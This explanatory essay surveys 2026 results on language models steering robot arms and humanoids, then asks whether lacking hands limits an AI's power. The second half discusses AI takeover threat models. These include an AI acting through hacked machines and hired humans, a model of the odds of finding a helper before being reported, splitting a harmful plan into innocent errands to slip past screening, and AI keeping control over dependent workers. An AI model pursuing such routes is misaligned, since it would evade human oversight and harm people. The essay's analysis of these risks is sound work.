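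Until the summer of 2026, language models mostly did badly at controlling robots. In January, *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) concluded that general-purpose models were good enough for manipulation tasks that were hard mainly because of the planning. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the strongest models failed at robot control unless people gave them ready-made building blocks. In July, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested several language models on steering a simulated arm through kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. The models completed between 0 and 5.5% of the tasks.

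On September 3 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents it as the leading model for computer use, software engineering, science and professional work. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, recounts that OpenAI also showed three-dimensional models Astra had made of a house and a car's transmission, which led people to wonder whether it could control a robot. The following week Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, connected Astra to a robot arm with some paintbrushes and asked for a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The arm cost about 150 dollars, according to 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). The fifth attempt was strikingly good.

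### How a language model steers a robot

In the simplest arrangement, the model chooses every movement itself:

1. A person connects the robot's cameras and motors to the model and describes the robot in writing, including the shape of its gripper.
2. The model receives the task in ordinary words, the latest camera pictures and the arm's current position.
3. It replies with numbers for where the gripper should go, how it should turn, and whether it should open or close.
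4. Conventional software works out the joint angles and moves the arm.
5. The model receives new pictures, sees what happened and chooses the next movement.

The software in step 4 spares the model a lot of work. Take a flat arm with an upper part of length a and a forearm of length b. To reach a point at distance d from the shoulder, the elbow has to bend away from straight by an angle θ, where

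cos θ = (d² − a² − b²) / (2ab).

With a = 30 cm, b = 25 cm and d = 40 cm, this gives 0.05, so the elbow bends by about 87 degrees. Such calculations are now routine, though Dreyfus thought they would become too hard for programmers as the number of joints grew. The model only has to work out where the gripper should be, which is closer to what it does when it arranges objects in design software.

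The model can also write a program in advance that runs the robot. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026), written for the data company Toloka, compared this approach with direct control by the model on a real two-armed robot. Each of 20 scenes had three objects and two containers, and the robot had to put a named object in the right container. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 90% of the time when it looked at the pictures and steered the robot directly, but a program it wrote succeeded 30% of the time. The program usually failed on oddly shaped objects such as clamps, because GPT-6 Astra had to anticipate every case when writing it. Symbolic AI had the same weakness.

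Language models control robots less well without feedback and memory. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes experiments on a simulation platform, RoboColiseum, in which testers removed parts of the set-up. When they removed the report of how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average time rose from 32.5 to 58 minutes. When they removed the record of earlier steps, GPT-6 Astra put a block into its box in only two of four layouts, down from all four. In both failures it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same unsuccessful movement. Four layouts are very few, but one would expect this kind of failure from a system that cannot remember what it has tried.

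### What the models achieved

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.48% of 2,100 trials on RoboDojo, a benchmark of two-armed manipulation. This success rate is low, but it was higher than that of any of the 40 trained robot policies on the public leaderboard.

GPT-6 Astra's advantage was greatest at transferring to new layouts. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) reports that when RoboDojo's organisers place the objects at random, trained policies typically keep only 12 to 16% of their success, while GPT-6 Astra keeps 87%. If both succeeded on half their attempts in a familiar layout, a trained policy would succeed on 6 to 8% in a random one, and GPT-6 Astra on about 43%. Many of the trained policies had evidently learned where objects were in their training examples, much as Physical Intelligence's robot seems to have learned the position of particular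 locks.

XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, tests models on real robots. Its Ember-0 test has 16 tasks for a two-armed robot, and the model attempts each one 30 times. Six workstations running in parallel can complete all 480 attempts in a day. People label the completed steps, failed grasps and collisions. 凤凰网's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 19.6% and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 41.2% two months later.

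GPT-6.2 Astra also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done on this test before. Earlier models had failed to spread out the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts. Astra's largest gain was in picking up bread with tongs, from 10% to 90%. Each of the 16 tasks counts equally, so this gain added 5 percentage points to the average. The other 16.6 points came from the remaining tasks, which include tilting a tray to roll a ball into a bowl, pulling a towel to bring a toy within reach and moving a potato crisp without crushing it.

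The firm Artificial Analysis tested language models on real robot arms in October and on a simulated humanoid in November. The November test, *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), used the Unitree G1, which has 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the files it wrote, such as notes and code. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. Every scene began with a copy of the same files, so the model could not learn from one scored attempt to the next.

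GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. One of the ten tasks was to find a checkmate in one move and play it on the board, whereas Deep Blue relied on a person to move its pieces.

GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 61 comes from very uneven results across tasks. It succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. It also walked to its goal without disturbing a package every time, as did every other model. Those four tasks account for 40 of the 61 successes. It never managed to load laundry into a washing machine, and it succeeded in 21 of 50 episodes across the other five tasks.

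### Where they failed

No model in the humanoid test got any laundry into the machine. In 90 attempts between them, the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack. A person would find both jobs easier than the abacus task, so Moravec's paradox still showed in this test.

Precise fitting was another weakness. 虎嗅网 describes tests in which GPT-6 Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. The block can be several centimetres off target and still land in the bowl, but the puzzle piece must line up almost exactly with its slot and can jam if it touches the edge at an angle.

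The robotics company Galbot measured the same contrast more thoroughly. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra alone, Physical Intelligence's vision-language-action model π0.5 alone, and a combination in which π0.5 proposed movements and GPT-6 Astra accepted or replaced them. All the tests below were in simulation.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra alone | π0.5 alone | Both together |
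|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly picking and placing with one arm (success rate) | 98% | 36% | 92% |
| Ten RoboDojo tasks with two arms (success rate) | 26% | 16% | 48% |
| Ten tasks with many-jointed hands (score with partial credit) | 16.6 | 44.2 | 61.6 |

The comparisons in the first two rows put π0.5 at a disadvantage. It had no training on the picking and placing tasks, and Galbot deliberately chose most of its ten RoboDojo tasks from those on which π0.5 did worst. In the last row, π0.5 had trained on 100 demonstrations of each task and did far better than the language model. GPT-6 Astra scored 4 out of 100 at hanging up a mug with these hands, against 62 for π0.5. GPT-6 Astra sometimes pushed the object away when it closed all the fingers at once. In one trial, the combined system reported success while an egg that should have been upright lay on its side.

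The combination did best on the two harder sets of tasks, although GPT-6 Astra generated or corrected only 12 to 14% of the movement steps. In the tests with hands, its corrections mostly dealt with missed grasps, dropped objects and bad placements.

On RoboColiseum, four leading general models beat a specialised policy at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to it at opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. 华尔街见闻 gives the example of a model that recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When the testers told it to take hold of the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. The model could make the movement but lacked a piece of common sense about pots. An instruction supplied that, but is unlikely to fix the problem with the puzzle piece.

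Walking is harder still if the model has to control the body in detail. Galbot had GPT-6 Astra generate a humanoid's movements across an obstacle course, which a trained controller then carried out. The humanoid did not reach the end in any of five attempts. In July, Berman and colleagues found that models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but did much better when they gave general directions to a trained walking policy.

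### Speed and cost

Galbot's 30-second walking run took 250 requests to the model, which averaged 39.86 seconds each. That comes to

250 × 39.86 = 9,965 seconds,

or about 2 hours 46 minutes of thinking for half a minute of movement. It was possible only because the simulator stopped the clock while the model thought. Berman and colleagues also paused their simulator, and estimated that controlling a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second. The models of July managed 0.2 to 0.4 even without reasoning first, so they were 200 to 400 times too slow.

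A real robot that loses its balance keeps falling while the model computes its next action. Delay matters much less for an arm on a workbench, because a cup on a table stays where it is, so slow models could do well on XDOF's robots. GPT-6.2 Astra took an average of 10.1 seconds per prediction there, compared with 15 for GPT-6 Astra. A task with 30 predictions would still mean about five minutes of waiting. The robot also cannot adjust its grip during the wait, so if a shirt starts to slip, the correction comes too late.

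Toropov put the cost of steering his robot at about 5 dollars an episode. A person paid 30 dollars an hour who took 20 seconds to put an object in a container would cost 17 cents. Harder tasks cost more. In Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the best language model finished one in ten of the hardest tasks on a version of RoboDojo with real robots. Counting failed attempts, each finished task took about 30 minutes and cost about 115 dollars. An average attempt therefore cost about 11.50 dollars, and most of the cost of a finished task came from failures. If nine in ten attempts succeeded, a finished task would cost about 13 dollars at the same price for running the model.

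Developers may be able to avoid much of this cost by using the large model to train a smaller one. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), language models wrote programs that opened a simulated gift box and moved a block out of it. The programs, which could read the objects' exact positions from the simulator, succeeded 96.7% of the time. The researchers then trained π0.5 on 1,000 successful runs, giving it only camera images and the robot's own position. Its success rate rose from 0% to 53%, the same as when Claude Opus 5.5 steered the robot step by step. π0.5 took about two minutes per task, compared with about 29 for Claude Opus 5.5.

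The trained policy also succeeded in 55% of attempts with object positions, appearances and physics that it had not seen in training. The experiment covered only two tasks, both with rigid objects, and nobody had yet tried the policy on a real robot. But it shows how a language model can produce the movement data that robotics lacks, at least where simulation is realistic.

### Whether general knowledge explains the results

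Phillip Isola, a computer scientist at MIT, thinks that general models could soon become competent at using robots as tools, just as they already use calculators and web browsers. Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, says the usual reasons for doubt were that the models were too slow, had a poor sense of space and did not understand cause and effect in the physical world. He wrote in September that these limits were "starting to melt away", but acknowledged that robots controlled by language models still performed far worse than dedicated systems.

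The best evidence for his view is that models that are better at programming also tend to be better at controlling robots. Playground compared 21 language models and found a rank correlation of 0.81 between coding ability and its own robot rating. This could partly be because the richest laboratories do well at everything, but the correlation is still hard to reconcile with the idea that movement is a wholly separate skill. Galbot's single-arm results also support his view. On tasks that neither had seen, GPT-6 Astra did much better than a policy trained on real robot recordings.

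GPT-6.2 Astra fits this explanation less well. Its robot rating is 382 points higher than its coding ability predicts. In Playground's system, a lead of L points gives odds of outscoring a rival of

10^(L/400) to 1,

so 382 points correspond to odds of about 9 to 1. Most of the models released before October sat fairly close to the trend. Playground believes that laboratories have started to fine-tune their models for robots, but concedes that public results cannot establish this. OpenAI certainly has a motive. 虎嗅网 reports that it once closed its robotics team because robot data was so expensive, and that it now plans to build humanoids. More practice with three-dimensional software, or better vision, could also explain some of the improvement.

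General knowledge is therefore a good explanation of what GPT-6 Astra could do in September, but it probably explains only part of what GPT-6.2 Astra could do in November. If OpenAI did add robot training, the November results are weaker evidence of how much a model can learn about controlling robots from text and images alone. They would suggest that robot training works better when it starts from a more capable general model, which is also the idea behind vision-language-action models.

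Playground's claims about the pace of progress warrant more caution, partly because the company sells robot evaluations and benefits if people think the field is moving too fast to follow without them. It calculates that the leading policy's odds of beating π0, a robot policy from 2024, have doubled every five weeks since September, after doubling every five months for two years. But these odds don't measure how much a robot can do, since a policy that completes three tasks in ten may be useless to a buyer and still almost always outscore one that completes one in ten.

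The five-week figure also depends heavily on two releases. The lead stayed near 20 to 1 for most of the autumn, and then Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra raised it to about 104 to 1 within eight days in November. Playground projects that the best system will finish nine in ten of the hardest RoboDojo tasks if the recent pace continues for a year, but only about a quarter at the slower two-year pace. The gap between these projections suggests how little anyone knows about the future pace. XDOF's results are better evidence of fast progress because they count completed tasks on the same real robots.

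Other researchers doubt that general models will replace specialised ones, however fast they improve. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that GPT-6 Astra would not "just take over everything" in robotics, because it is slow and reacts poorly to sudden changes. Williams adds that it is much too large to run on board a robot, which would probably need a small model of its own in case the internet connection failed. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks one large model could eventually handle both reasoning and movement. Shen and Zhang disagree mainly about engineering, and both would be partly right if large models trained small, fast ones, as in the gift-box experiment.

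### What becomes of the explanations

These results count most clearly against the view that text and pictures contain almost no information about physical skill. The failure of Physical Intelligence's comparison model in December 2025 had seemed to support that view, but GPT-6 Astra is far more capable than that model, reasons between movements, and leaves the joint angles to other software. With those advantages, it could use general knowledge to guide an arm through many simple tasks.

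The shortage of recorded movement still matters, but less uniformly than Goldberg's estimate of a 100,000-year gap suggests. A good general model can apparently pick things up and put them down without a large record of movement. For many-jointed hands, 100 demonstrations per task helped more than all the knowledge in GPT-6 Astra. Text describes where to put a mug much better than how to close fingers around it.

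Brooks's argument about touch is weaker than it was in 2025. XDOF's robots have no sense of touch, yet GPT-6.2 Astra improved at handling crisps and tied a knot using cameras alone. Touch may still help, and a language model can use it. In *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision--Tactile--Language--Action Models* (2026), GPT-6-Astra first studied experts' movements and the accompanying changes in contact, and wrote guidance for itself. It then received camera images and readings from the robot's fingertips, and outperformed models that developers had trained to combine touch, vision and language. A general model can apparently learn to interpret such readings from some demonstrations, without extensive training on touch first.

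The remaining explanation is that contact itself is difficult. This would predict GPT-6 Astra's 2 successes in 20 with the puzzle piece, especially since the model cannot correct its errors quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score at fitting parts on the conveyor is encouraging, but simulated parts may slide into place more easily than real ones. The success with tongs was on a real robot, so at least some tasks that depend on contact are becoming possible.

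In Dreyfus's terms, GPT-6 Astra steers a robot like a learner rather than an expert, pausing to reason before every movement, and it can do this with an arm it has never used. Dreyfus was right that such deliberation is a poor way to catch a slipping shirt or keep a body upright, but he did not foresee that a machine could use it to produce examples from which a faster machine learns to act without deliberating.

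## Whether lacking hands limits an AI's power

Some people see the clumsiness of robots as a reason not to fear AI. A forum post that tries to answer them, *Memetic Judo #2*, opens with a typical version of their argument. As long as nobody puts a strong AI inside robot bodies, "its options for affecting the real world are very limited", and it would probably not turn against people while it needs them to maintain its servers and power supply. In steps, the inference is roughly this:

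1. Large effects on the world require skilled physical action.
2. AI systems cannot do this themselves.
3. They cannot get people or existing machines to do it for them.
4. All of this will stay true for a long time.
5. So AI systems will have little power for a long time, whatever they can work out.

According to the post, people who argue this way probably haven't thought much about what an AI could do without a body. That is unfair to the best-known sceptics, most of whom also had other reasons for doubt.

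### Who made the argument

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, relied mainly on the first premise. In *Thinkism* (The Technium, 2008), he accepted that a machine smarter than people might appear by 2045, but expected "not much" to happen the next day. He thought people who predicted otherwise had confused intelligence with work. "To be useful artificial intelligences have to be embodied in the world", he wrote, and the world would often limit their speed. Most of his examples are scientific experiments, which take time whoever runs them. His argument is about speed, and he never claimed that an AI would be harmless or unable to get people to work for it.

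Brooks came closer to arguing that lacking hands limits an AI's power in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, November 2014). He wrote that a malevolent AI would need "the dexterous hands and/or other tools that could out manipulate people", as well as intentions, a direct understanding of the world, and enough understanding of people to outwit them. He expected all this to take centuries. He spent much more of the essay on understanding than on hands. His company's vacuum cleaner, the Roomba, for example, could clean a house without knowing that houses or people existed.

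Brooks therefore used every premise except the one about getting help, which he didn't discuss. The words "other tools" also leave a gap in his argument. If a computer network or a hired worker counts as a tool, an AI might not need dexterous hands.

The programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski considered whether an AI could get help. In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published on Idle Words, he asked how the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, would get his cat into a carrier. Hawking could study the cat's behaviour and try to persuade it, but if the cat refused, his intelligence would not help him. Cegłowski thought an AI on a server would be in the same position, because it "would have to talk to people to get what it wants".

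Cegłowski did not think hands would solve the AI's problem. He said that Einstein, though burly, would still have had trouble with an unwilling cat. He also cited the Australian soldiers who, in the 1930s, had trucks and machine guns but failed to defeat the emus that were troubling farmers. These examples are about the limits of intelligence in general, so better robots would not have changed his mind.

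A lack of hands could limit the harm an AI can do, its ability to survive without people, or how fast machines take over physical work. Each limit needs separate evidence, because an AI might need only one person to deliver a package but millions to keep its power stations and chip factories running.

### Acting through software

Software can already do physical damage through machines that other people have built and connected. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, changed the speed of centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant until many of them broke. In December 2015 attackers took remote control of equipment at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. People wrote the software and directed both attacks, but they didn't need to touch the centrifuges or the switches.

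Both cases also show why hands still matter. The Iranian plant's control systems had no internet connection, so somebody probably carried the worm in on a USB drive. In Ukraine, technicians restored the electricity within hours by working the switches by hand at the substations. People who can reach a machine can often disconnect it or run it without its software, and an AI without helpers on site can't stop them.

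In much of the modern economy, the people giving orders need no manual skill. Holden Karnofsky, who has written widely on AI risk, explains how AIs could be dangerous without bodies by comparing them to skilled people who act only over the internet. In Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, he argues that even AIs no more capable than people could come to outnumber them and control more resources. A person with a computer can trade, run a company or break into a network, and AI systems can now do some of this work too. Binder (2026) reports in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that the US government temporarily put export controls on the model Claude Fable 5 because of its hacking abilities.

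The first premise is therefore false if it means that the AI itself must have the skill. It is more plausible if it means that someone or something must eventually move physical objects, but then the argument depends on whether an AI can get people or machines to do that for it.

### Acting through people

Hawking could have asked someone else to pick up the cat, which weakens Cegłowski's comparison. He needed help with almost every physical task, yet he ran a research group and wrote books that sold millions of copies. An AI would also need some people's help, but they wouldn't have to be the people it was trying to affect.

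People who worry about AI made this reply early on. Kelly was attacking a scenario from the Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded. In it, an AI designs a set of proteins, emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories and receives the results by courier two days later. Kelly reasonably objected to the speed of the science, but not to the emails, which take the place of hands. Somebody would still have to open the parcels and mix the contents, though the passage Kelly quotes doesn't mention this person.

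According to Idle Words's summary of *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI that understood people's emotions well enough could persuade them to give it access to factories. Bostrom lists six abilities that an AI would have to master to take over the world, which include social manipulation, hacking and economic productivity but not manual skill.

Cegłowski replied that a much more intelligent machine might be no better at thinking like a person than people are at thinking like a cat. This doubt was reasonable in 2016, but it applies less to language models, which learn from what people write. An AI may also not need to be extraordinarily persuasive, because employers get people to do things every day by paying them.

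In February 2026 Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* lists jobs such as counting pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour, and describes an agent helping to run a convention that noticed the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that, by the company's own count, more than 776,000 people had signed up by July.

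The number of sign-ups is a poor measure of how much work there is. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 jobs that were publicly visible on 20 February. Together these jobs offered 12,049 places, since one advertisement can be for hundreds of workers. The site's homepage listed the same number as its total of "bounties", so the 11,000 job ads that Semafor mentions were probably places too.

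Mehta and Deshkumar found the following:

| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Jobs posted through software channels | 99 of 303 |
| Typical pay (median) | 25 dollars per worker |
| Applications | 50,953 |
| Places filled | About 295 of 12,049 |
| Jobs marked as completed | 37, of which 35 had no place filled |
| Jobs that people could do remotely | 91.7% |

Willing workers were therefore plentiful, but few got any work. It is also unclear how many of the employers were AI agents, because a person can post a job through a software channel and an agent can use the ordinary website. Two accounts looked more like agents. One had the name of a coding assistant and posted parts of a larger task, and the other asked for an urgent delivery. Most of the jobs didn't require anyone to be in a particular place, and some only involved following an account on social media. One of the researchers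 followed an Instagram page for such a job and sent in a screenshot, but never got a reply or any money.

In a statement published by Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, RentAHuman describes more ambitious trials, including a laundromat that an AI manages, but gives no results. The arrangement makes sense, though, because a laundromat's customers and staff can load the washing machines, which the best language models could not do even in simulation in November 2026.

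*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that by hiring people an AI agent gains "all the physical capabilities a human actor has access to", such as driving and moving objects. This is right about skill, because an AI that hires a plumber gets the use of the plumber's hands and tacit knowledge without anyone having to put that knowledge into words.

An AI has less control over a human worker than over a robot arm. The arm carries out the commands its control policy outputs, but a worker may misunderstand, do the job badly, lie about having done it, or refuse. These problems hardly arise with a simple, harmless errand such as delivering beer, or with moving Deep Blue's pieces, as IBM's staff did, but they would be serious in a long and obviously criminal project.

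A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose an AI asks one stranger after another for help. Each has a chance p of agreeing and a chance q of reporting the request, and otherwise ignores it. The chance that somebody agrees before anybody reports it is

p / (p + q).

If 1% of the people an AI asks would agree to do something plainly illegal and 1% would report it, the AI is as likely to be exposed first as to find a helper first. If 30% would agree to an innocent-looking errand and 0.1% would report it, the AI finds a helper first 99.7% of the time. A harmful plan might consist partly of such errands. Mehta and Deshkumar note that workers see the description of their own task but not its purpose, and often can't tell who is employing them. The website labelled 300 of the 303 jobs as coming from a human, including all 99 that arrived through software channels.

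The researchers also tested seven simple rules for screening the advertisements, which flagged 52 suspicious jobs with only one false alarm. Rules like these would catch crude requests, such as an offer to pay for fake accounts, but would be less effective against a plan in which each request is harmless on its own.

AI agents can therefore get people to do ordinary paid work for them, and nobody has shown that they can't get people to do harmful work. The evidence from RentAHuman doesn't show that AI agents can organise anything large. But people with no physical skill of their own have organised large crimes, and an AI that matched their abilities would have much the same options.

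The remaining premises, about the AI's own physical skill, still hold fairly well for household work in late 2026, but no longer hold for many simple tasks with rigid objects. Brooks's forecast of centuries now looks much too long, because robots have improved greatly even within single years. An AI that can find helpers wouldn't have to wait for robots to improve further.

### Surviving without people

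An AI has much more use for hands if it has to keep itself running. People do a large part of the work of fuelling and repairing power stations, replacing worn-out chips, and running the mines, chemical plants and some of the most complicated factories in the world that are needed to make new ones.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, defined a self-sufficient AI population in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, as a set of AI systems, together with the machines that power, build and repair them, that could keep making copies of itself if every human suddenly died. Having the ability to do the necessary work is not enough to make AI systems self-sufficient. They might know how to run a power station with robots, but if people had kept running the stations themselves, the robots might not exist when they were needed.

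Cotra thinks that AI self-sufficiency is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it will take much longer. In their debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, he gave a median estimate of 50 years, with less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. Lee has doubted stories of machine domination for years, and Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014) summarises an article in which he gave five reasons against them.

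Cotra and Lee disagree partly about what is wrong with today's humanoid robots. Cotra thinks they mainly lack good enough control, which better AI would supply. Lee thinks their bodies are also inadequate compared with human bodies, which have very capable hands, can work for decades and heal their own cuts. A robot whose elbow motor fails after a week is of little use, however clever it is. Lee mentions Starship, which makes delivery robots that are little more than boxes on wheels. The robots already worked well when he visited the company. Six years later, it had grown a great deal, but its robots were still not everywhere.

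Lee also points to tacit knowledge. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that no one has written down. Cotra replies that companies have good commercial reasons to train AI on this work before any such crisis, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the missing knowledge by trial and error. Her first point fits what has happened with other tacit skills, which machines learned once there was a record to learn from. But it applies better to valuable work in chip factories than to work at the thousands of obscure suppliers behind them.

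Lee expects automation to stop just short of replacing people. A fixed machine will often do 95 to 99% of a job more cheaply than a humanoid robot, and a person will do the rest. The remaining work is also spread out, so if something goes wrong at a mine in Chile, someone has to be there.

Some rough numbers show why this matters. Cotra and Lee both accept tens of millions as a reasonable guess at how many people it takes to sustain today's AI systems. If the figure is 30 million, automating 99% of their work would leave enough for 300,000. But suppose the work is spread over 100,000 sites, and each needs one person present at all times. A week has 168 hours, so with 40-hour shifts the number of workers is

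100,000 × 168 / 40 = 420,000.

Because every site would need someone there, more people would stay employed than the amount of work requires. The number of sites is hypothetical. A robot that could handle unexpected problems would replace many of these people.

The people who remained might not need much skill. Cotra imagines workers who wear cameras and earpieces and do what an AI tells them. Lee agrees this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything themselves, although he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. He thinks an AI would need tens of millions of these workers, while Cotra thinks it might eventually need only thousands. This matters because an AI might find a few thousand willing or coerced people, but it could hardly control tens of millions without anyone noticing.

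An AI's dependence on human labour gives people some protection. Cotra points out that AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. An AI that understood this and wanted to survive would have a strong reason to keep people alive. This dependence does not protect people from an AI that makes a mistake or doesn't care about its own survival, or from a person who uses AI to do harm.

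An AI's lack of hands also gives people much less protection against losing control. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep control while still depending on people for important physical tasks. Human rulers have often depended on the labour of people they oppressed. To strike, workers have to recognise the danger and act together, and an AI that ran their communications and paid their wages could make both difficult.

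Binder, a researcher at the funding organisation Coefficient Giving, thinks the need for labour also protects people from their own governments. States have needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given citizens some influence over their rulers. Rulers who live off oil revenue can already ignore their people, and he warns that full automation could put every state in that position. On this view, machines with skilled hands could make ordinary people less powerful even if the AI always obeyed somebody.

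### How fast robots could multiply

Once an AI can control robots well, copying the software takes almost no time, but each robot still has to be manufactured. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. They distrust this trend because the numbers are small and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity.

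They therefore looked at what a factory needs. In China, a company in a hurry could build one in six to nine months. In the West it would usually take more than two years, although converting a car factory might take only six to ten months. Most parts are plentiful. The scarcest are precision gearboxes, which turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. The world makes about 3 million of one important type a year, and a typical humanoid uses six, so existing supply would be enough for

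3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year,

even if every gearbox went into a humanoid. Highly dexterous hands would make the shortage worse, since they could triple the number of gearboxes in each robot.

Suppose that robots suddenly became useful enough at the end of 2027 for demand to be almost unlimited. Denain and Rivière think that production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible. At 3 million a year, building 30 million robots would take ten years, even if none wore out. But humanoids would not have to do all the work, since many jobs suit a fixed arm or a machine on wheels.

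In an interview that Rodriguez summarises, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expects a much faster change, with superintelligent systems converting car factories and creating a robot economy within months. Wartime production makes this hard to believe, since the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry during the Second World War, despite ample money and urgency. But Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people manage the expansion, and they leave out robots that help to build other robots. Their figures therefore don't rule out Kokotajlo's scenario, though converting a single factory takes most of the time he allows.

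Binder estimates how fast production could grow once robots build robots. He uses official US tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and calculates how quickly the whole system could reproduce itself if it also manufactured its own workers. He finds that physical output could double about once a year, or in well under two years if he includes construction delays. The research group Forethought made a similar case for an "industrial explosion" in 2025.

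A much simpler model gives the idea. Suppose that machines produce new machines worth a fraction a of their own value each year, after replacing whatever wears out, and that their owners reinvest a share s of this output. The time it takes the stock of machines to double, in years, is

ln 2 / ln(1 + sa).

If a is 1 and the owners reinvest everything, the stock doubles every year. If they reinvest half, it doubles every 1.7 years, or about 20 months, which matches Binder's figure. He argues that today's economy grows far more slowly because there would be no workers for the extra factories.

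The start would be slower, because few of the necessary robots exist. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. He also expects robots to pay for themselves quickly. A $30,000 robot that replaces a worker costing $30 an hour recovers its price in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of working around the clock. At a quarter of human speed, it would need 24 weeks. It would still be an excellent investment if it lasted for years, but a poor one if it needed constant repair.

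Critics of these estimates point to limits on land, energy and raw materials. Finding a new deposit and preparing to mine it can take more than a decade, and building the mine takes several more years. If demand for a metal doubles every year and a mine takes three years to build, companies have to start building for eight times the current demand. Binder replies that mining is only about 1% of output, so even much higher costs would do little to slow growth. That answers the objection about cost better than the one about time, since extra money doesn't always speed up exploration or permits.

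Binder also considers the possibility that robots never learn some tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone whose job had disappeared could switch to the remaining tasks. This assumes that people could learn those tasks and would move to wherever the work was. Lee's mine in Chile is a good objection to that assumption, because an office worker who has lost their job in Ohio can't help when a conveyor jams at the mine.

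Engineers might avoid much of the need for dexterity by redesigning the work. Eric Drexler, best known for his writing on nanotechnology, argues in *Toward deep automation* (AI Prospects) that AI's ability to design products and machines together will matter more than its ability to control robots. A factory can use parts that machines can easily assemble, and a robot arm can have a tool bolted on instead of a hand to pick it up. Lee accepts a version of this point and suggests cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if other machines had bigger knobs.

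Redesign works best for new products and factories. It helps much less with things already built for human hands, such as cables on telephone poles and pipes in crawl spaces. Robots could therefore make most new goods while people still did many of the repairs.
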